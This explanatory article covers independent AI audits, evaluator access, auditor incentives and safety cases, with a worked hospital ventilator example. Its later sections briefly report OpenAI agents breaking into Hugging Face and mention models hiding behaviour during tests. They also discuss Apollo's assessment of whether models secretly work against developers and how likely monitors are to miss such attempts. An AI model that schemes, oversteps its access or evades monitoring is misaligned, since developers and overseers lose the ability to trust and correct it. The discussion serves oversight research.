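Companies also decide how long outsiders can test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Because SecureBio disclosed how long it had, readers can at least tell that a clean result would have come from a short search.

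Control over publication can matter more than money. METR reviewed another section of the August risk report under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

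A company's power to block publication of a review affects what readers can infer from published reviews, even if the company never uses it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three most critical. The other seven reviewers can truthfully state that the company redacted nothing, but the public will still get too favourable a picture. Giving reviewers the right to announce that a review exists, whatever it concludes, would reveal that some were missing while disclosing little of the company's confidential information.

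An evaluator may also censor itself. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. METR has also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

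One proposal is for companies and governments to pay into a common fund, so that no developer pays its own evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports the idea, and Anthropic has endorsed it. A fund would remove one reason for evaluators to be lenient, but it wouldn't help those that depend on a company's permission for access.

### Would a market reward lenient auditors?

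Some proposals would give private auditors a formal role. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, promotes another. The government would set standards for outcomes and license *independent verification organisations* to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from a licensed verifier and would receive some protection from lawsuits in return.

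Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed". His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, so strict agencies lost business at once. The penalties for being too generous came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave the same way, competing on speed and cost while doing the minimum the government requires.

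Advocates of licensing answer that a verifier that fails to uphold the government's standards can lose its licence and therefore all its business. They also expect competing verifiers to improve the science of testing by looking for better and cheaper methods. Freedman argues that independent verifiers would separate factual questions from political ones. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers without dropping them as clients.

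Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government certification too. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but he thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation.

The disagreement depends largely on how soon anyone would notice a bad audit. If a verifier certifies that a model refuses certain requests and customers find within a week that it doesn't, the verifier could realistically lose its licence. If it wrongly certifies that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, years may still pass without one, and the government would have no bad outcome to punish. Licensing could therefore work reasonably well for claims about tests and safeguards but badly for the overall judgment that the risk is acceptable.

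Audits under the DSA lend Scholl some support, because X was able to replace the auditor that had criticised it. Nothing in the system prevented X from choosing the new auditor for its leniency, though the replacement doesn't prove that it did.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to expose poor audits earlier. It would be a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies' accounts. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. If the nonprofit re-examined a sample of audits every year, a lenient auditor could lose its accreditation before any disaster, but the nonprofit would need access to the same confidential evidence as the auditors.

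### Voluntary promises and pending laws

In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that President Trump presented after meeting them. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep the promise about auditors with either a four-day test or an eleven-week investigation. The document was a sign that the administration planned no regulation for now.

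California has gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. A definition would matter because auditors who have to interpret broad duties can reach very different opinions on similar conduct, as happened in the DSA audits.

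Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. But Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent companies from running tests just for show.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits, publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

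Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at "acceptable levels". This requires a judgment of overall risk, and METR could agree with Anthropic's judgment of that risk but could not verify it. The auditor's opinion would be more useful if it also had to list which test results the auditor had reproduced, which safeguards it had seen working, and what it had accepted on the company's word. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, has called for a committee vote on the bill.

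## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out how a judgment such as "the risk is acceptable" depends on particular tests, safeguards and promises. An auditor who can see those links can identify which claims would invalidate the conclusion if they were false, and check those first.

### How a safety case is built

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Until then, regulators had mainly checked compliance with fixed rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set a goal, and the operator chose how to meet it and had to argue that it had done so. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, the railways after a fire at King's Cross and a train crash at Clapham, and high-rise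 housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

A widely cited definition of a safety case, from a British defence standard, requires the argument to cover "a specific application in a specific operating environment". For example, a drone that is safe enough over farmland may be too dangerous over a city.

To illustrate these parts, suppose a hospital wants to use a model that advises doctors on when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator.

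- The *top-level goal* is what the case has to establish, here that doctors can use the model without unacceptable risk to patients.
- A *claim* is a true-or-false statement that the goal depends on, such as "at most 4% of the patients the model calls ready are not."
- *Evidence* is the material behind a claim, such as test results for past patients.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the past patients resemble those the hospital treats now.
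- *Context* sets the limits, such as adult patients, one intensive care unit and one version of the model.
- An *assumption* is a statement that the case relies on without supporting it, such as "the bedside monitors give correct readings."

In a safety case, smaller claims support larger ones, so the argument branches like a tree. Engineers often draw it as boxes and arrows using Goal Structuring Notation.

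An auditor can verify a piece of evidence and still reject the claim it is meant to support, because the argument linking the two may fail. For example, the results of a test on 1,000 children may be correct for every child but reveal little about adults.

### What the 2020 guidance proposed

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute recommended this method in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. *Annexe 5* of the guidance presents *assurance cases* as a way to organise process-based explanations. Assurance cases have the same structure as safety cases but can also be used to argue for other properties, such as fairness.

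The annexe names four top-level goals: fairness, responsibility, safety and performance, and beneficial impact. These correspond to four of the six types of explanation. The other two types, rationale and data, don't have goals of their own, which makes sense because people usually want to know about a model's data or reasons to judge something else. In the annexe's example, a claim about data supports the goal of fairness. The claim is that the outcome a model learns to predict doesn't reflect structural discrimination.

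The annexe also describes how to open a case to auditors. The organisation gives the person affected a short summary and gives experts a fuller version. It keeps the evidence in a repository, where a limited group of assessors and auditors can see material that is commercially sensitive or private. The repository would save an auditor from searching through thousands of files for the evidence behind a particular sentence. But the guidance isn't a statutory code, so an organisation can build the repository without giving outsiders access.

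One of the annexe's examples shows how weak the evidence in such a repository can be. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that developers trained it on deliberately distorted inputs that imitate harsh conditions, and the evidence is a record of this training. An auditor who reads the record can corroborate that the training took place, but not that it worked. To check whether it worked, the auditor would have to distort some new inputs and run the model on them. The annexe calls for evidence to be "repeatable", and an auditor with access to the model should repeat as much of it as possible.

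### The ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and Lawton, 2022) examines what explanation methods can contribute to a safety case. Its example is a machine learning system that supports decisions about when to wean patients, which means taking them off a ventilator. A patient weaned too early may struggle to breathe and need the ventilator again, while one weaned too late spends extra days exposed to its risks, such as infection.

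Safety engineers normally compare a system with its specification, for example by measuring whether a pump delivers the five millilitres an hour it is supposed to. The weaning model has no such specification because nobody can write down a complete rule for when a patient is ready to breathe alone. People also can't read the rules the model has learned. Explanation methods produce an approximate but readable account of those rules, which doctors can compare with what they know about breathing.

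Jia and colleagues used explanation methods to produce evidence about the weaning model, then placed that evidence in a safety argument to show which claims it supports. They concluded that the methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

Explanations can reveal faults that an accuracy test misses. Suppose the hospital's doctors usually take patients off ventilators in the morning, and the model learns to classify patients as ready when it is morning. The model would do well on the hospital's past records because they contain the same pattern. A method that ranks the model's inputs by importance could show that time of day affects its output more than the patient's oxygen level does, which any doctor would recognise as a fault.

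Finding only sensible medical signs in the ranking is much less informative, because the model may still combine them badly, for example by calling patients ready while they are breathing too fast. The ranking may also change with the method and its settings, as it does with LIME. Such explanations therefore give an auditor good grounds for rejecting a model but only modest support for accepting one.

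### Whether an explanation suits its user

Even a faithful explanation contributes little to safety if it reaches the wrong person or arrives too late. Ward and Habli (2020) turned this point into a reusable argument in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A pattern is a safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Theirs begins with the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and supports it with three smaller claims:

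- The *method* is right if it explains what the user needs explained and is faithful enough to the model.
- The *context* is right if the explanation reaches the right people, in the right place, at the right time. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, but a self-driving car may need to explain itself only after an incident.
- The *format* is right if those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli want a method judged on evidence of how satisfying its explanations are to users, how faithful they are to the model, and how relevant they are. They warn that a convincing explanation can still mislead. If a hospital surveys its doctors and 90% of them like the explanations, the result is evidence about the format but not about whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

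An auditor could test the fit more directly by measuring how much the explanations help doctors predict the model's advice for similar patients. This would adapt the method that Mayne and colleagues used on language models.

Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and a referral. Eye doctors work in a similar order, so they can look at the map before deciding whether to trust the diagnosis. Ward and Habli consider the map a faithful explanation by definition, because it is a working part of the system.

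An auditor with model access can verify that the second network receives only the map. But the map doesn't explain why the first network drew a boundary where it did, or why the second network diagnosed a disease from it. A doctor can disregard the diagnosis if the map is obviously wrong, but gets much less help if the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong.

Different people also need explanations at different stages. Developers can use them to find gaps in the data, doctors need them at the bedside, and investigators need them after an accident. Ward and Habli left testing the pattern with its intended users for future work.

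### A worked example

The safety case below is an illustration. It doesn't describe the system that Jia and colleagues studied, and all its figures are invented.

A hospital has bought a weaning model. The top-level claim in its safety case is that doctors in one intensive care unit can use version 3 of the model for adult patients without unacceptable risk. Part of the context is that a doctor makes every decision. The table gives one piece of evidence for each type of explanation.

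| Type | Claim | Evidence and access | Highest grade | Effect on the top-level claim if only asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons on the doctor's screen made a difference to the advice. | The auditor changes the named reading in 200 past cases and reruns the model. Query access. | Verified for those cases | It can stand only if doctors catch wrong advice without relying on the reasons. |
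| Data | The developer trained the model on adults similar to this unit's patients. | The auditor compares the training data with the original hospitals' admission records, then retrains the model. Records and model access. | Verified | It can stand, but only for the kinds of patient on whom the auditor has tested the model. |
| Fairness | Wrong "ready" advice is about as common for women as for men. | The auditor runs the model on the unit's past patients and compares the error rates. Model and records access. | Verified for patients whose outcome is known | It holds at most for patients on average, and could hide a high risk to women. |
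| Safety and performance | At most 4% of the patients the model calls ready are not. | The auditor compares the model's advice with what happened to past patients. Model and records access. | Verified for patients whom doctors took off the ventilator | It fails unless a trial has measured the harm directly. |
| Responsibility | Doctors examine each patient and catch at least 90% of wrong "ready" advice. | The auditor reads logs, interviews staff and gives doctors simulated patients with wrong advice. Records access and staff time. | Corroborated for daily practice, verified for the simulation | It fails unless the model is safe enough with no doctor to correct it. |
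| Impact | Patients do no worse with the model than without it. | An outside body draws lots to decide in which weeks doctors see the advice, and collects the outcomes. Records access and the hospital's cooperation. | Verified for the trial, within its margin of error | It supports a supervised trial, but not routine use. |

Retraining is a realistic check here because a model that takes a few dozen measurements as input can be small enough to train in hours. It isn't a realistic check for a large language model.

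Suppose the hospital accepts at most 10 premature removals for every 1,000 patients the model calls ready. If 4% of those patients are not ready, the model is wrong about 40 of them. In the simulation, doctors catch 90% of the wrong advice, which leaves four premature removals, within the limit. If the hospital only asserts that its doctors examine each patient, the auditor can't subtract the errors they would catch, so all 40 count against the limit. The top-level claim then fails, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

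The explanations can also make doctors less careful. A doctor who reads that a patient's breathing is steady may stop looking for other problems, even if steady breathing really was the reason for the advice. If doctors catch only 60% of the errors when the screen shows reasons, 16 patients come off the ventilator too early and the claim fails again. The auditor therefore has to run the simulation with the same screen the doctors use on the ward, and can't treat the rationale and responsibility evidence as independent of each other.

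The 4% is uncertain because it only covers patients whom doctors took off the ventilator. Suppose the model would have called 1,000 past patients ready, and doctors took 700 of them off. Of those, 28 needed the ventilator again, which is 4%. The doctors had doubts about the other 300 and kept them on it, so nobody knows how they would have managed without it. If half of them were not ready, the model was wrong about 178 patients in 1,000, and doctors who catch 90% of errors would still take about 18 patients off the ventilator too early. The auditor has verified the evidence about the 700 patients, but the argument for extending it to all 1,000 is weak.

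The impact trial avoids this problem because it measures what happens to patients when doctors do see the advice. But a trial may be too small to detect rare harm, so the hospital also needs the other evidence. If 300 patients take part and none dies because of wrong advice, the true rate of such deaths could still be as high as about 1%.

If the hospital asserts a claim without evidence, it can list the claim as an assumption and conclude that the risk is acceptable if doctors examine each patient before acting on the advice. The auditor doesn't have to treat the claim as false, and a regulator can decide whether to accept the condition or ask for evidence. If the hospital leaves the condition out, readers will think the conclusion is stronger than it is.

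### How newer frameworks treat evidence

Habli and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole setting in which people use a model. Their framework has four layers of argument. The first concerns ethics, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The second concerns the wider system, such as a hospital unit and its staff. The other two concern the model itself, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Explanations come mainly under a transparency argument, which supports the rest and must show that the format of the explanations suits the people who receive them.

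The framework requires a traceable link from each possible harm to a requirement, and from the requirement to a test. In one example, a model recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm the patient. On past cases, the model recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated those patients. The researchers then changed the model's inputs and penalised large dose changes during training, which reduced the model's rate to 8%.

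An auditor with the model and the cases could verify this count by repeating it. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the count doesn't show whether patients recover better. The safety case would need a further argument that 8% is acceptable.

Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, or frontier models, are a more recent idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of these models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In 2026 Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. These safety cases are difficult to make because a safety case normally covers one stated use, and the developer of a frontier model doesn't know all the ways people will use it. Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during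 tests, are worrying in any setting.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to create reusable templates, which they present in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. They sort claims into three types. A claim can state that a system is safe outright or by comparison with another, that it is safe within certain limits, or that it is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. They also sort evidence into seven families:

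- results of tests and user studies
- comparisons with people or other systems
- simulations and calculations of risk
- expert judgment
- mathematical proof
- records from real use
- explanations of a model's internal workings

The classification links about 40 of the studies directly to tests and user studies, but only 17 to records from real use and eight to comparisons.

These families classify evidence by how it was produced, so a test by the developer and the same test by an outsider belong to the same family, although an auditor would grade them differently. Lee and colleagues propose a separate *validator*, a tool that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to confirm that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards still work. A shared registry would then store the validated cases so that oversight bodies could trace changes between versions.

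They also warn that a company building on another company's language model may find that the model has changed without notice. The weaning model has a fixed version number, so the auditor knows when the evidence no longer applies. A hospital that relied on a chatbot service might not know that its safety case described an earlier version of the model.

### OpenAI's safety cases and who reviews them

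OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026, after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

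The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines covered this kind of training but not deployment. OpenAI recommends that developers store transcripts of their agents' actions where nobody can edit them afterwards, which would directly improve the evidence available to auditors. A developer then couldn't alter a transcript once an audit begins, but would still decide what to record.

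By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company reports that these requirements slow its releases and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, which suggests that a model can fail its reviews.

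OpenAI names two groups that may review its decisions, and neither is independent of the company. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open whether either group will examine any particular decision.

Outsiders have a narrower role. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.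 Transluce will receive safety case documents for a six-week study of the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. That study checks part of the evidence, but an outside review of a whole safety case would also have to examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Apollo's assessment comes closest to the structure of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months on four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers:

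1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An auditor can refute the third claim but not confirm it, and how strongly a clean record supports it depends on the fourth claim. Suppose models had made 20 attempts. If monitoring has a one in ten chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, there is a 12% chance that it missed all 20. If it has a nine in ten chance, the chance of missing all 20 is practically zero. An auditor who can only take the fourth claim on trust should therefore give little weight to the third.

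Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. An attested statement still depends on OpenAI's honesty, although a false one would probably have worse consequences for OpenAI than a careless remark in conversation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its findings, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

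In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. These limits matter most for claims about responsibility, such as whether a safety review involved real discussion or only a signature.

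### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

An organisation usually writes a safety case because it wants to use the system, so it may start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect support for it. The standard cautionary example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues cite the official 2009 review of the loss to warn that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little to improve safety. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

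Verifying each piece of evidence in a safety case doesn't reveal whether the company left out unfavorable results. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on an unsafe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one test passes the model is 64%. If the company reports only the passing results in its safety case, an auditor can confirm them without learning about the failures.

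One remedy is to record objections in the safety case itself. For the weaning model, a critic might write that the 4% error rate leaves out the 300 patients whom doctors kept on the ventilator. The hospital would then have to answer with new evidence, narrow its claim, or leave the objection visibly unanswered in the document. But a hospital that wants approval may record only objections it can easily answer.

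A safety case needs independent reviewers who can add their own objections. They should see a list of every test the organisation ran, including those it didn't cite, and preferably a test plan it wrote before it knew the results. A reviewer who sees only the finished case can find gaps in the reasoning but may miss evidence that was left out.

The third remedy is to state how much confidence each step deserves, and why. Habli and colleagues mark the points in their arguments that need a separate *confidence argument*. For example, a case that deals with every known danger is only as good as the search for dangers, so whoever writes the case has to explain who searched, how, and when the list was last updated.

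Stating confidence as a number also shows how quickly doubts add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Otherwise it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how much the claims tend to fail together. But these percentages are judgments, and an optimistic author can set them too high.

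Habli and colleagues defend safety cases as a way for companies to think continually about safety, which a document can't replace. They also acknowledge critics' points that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them because the idea seems sensible. Safety cases have been in use for sixty years, but the industries that use them also introduced better equipment and training over that period, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases helped. A regulator could gather better evidence by planting known flaws in copies of real safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find, much as an auditor can test an insurer's doctors with claims that contain a deliberate error.
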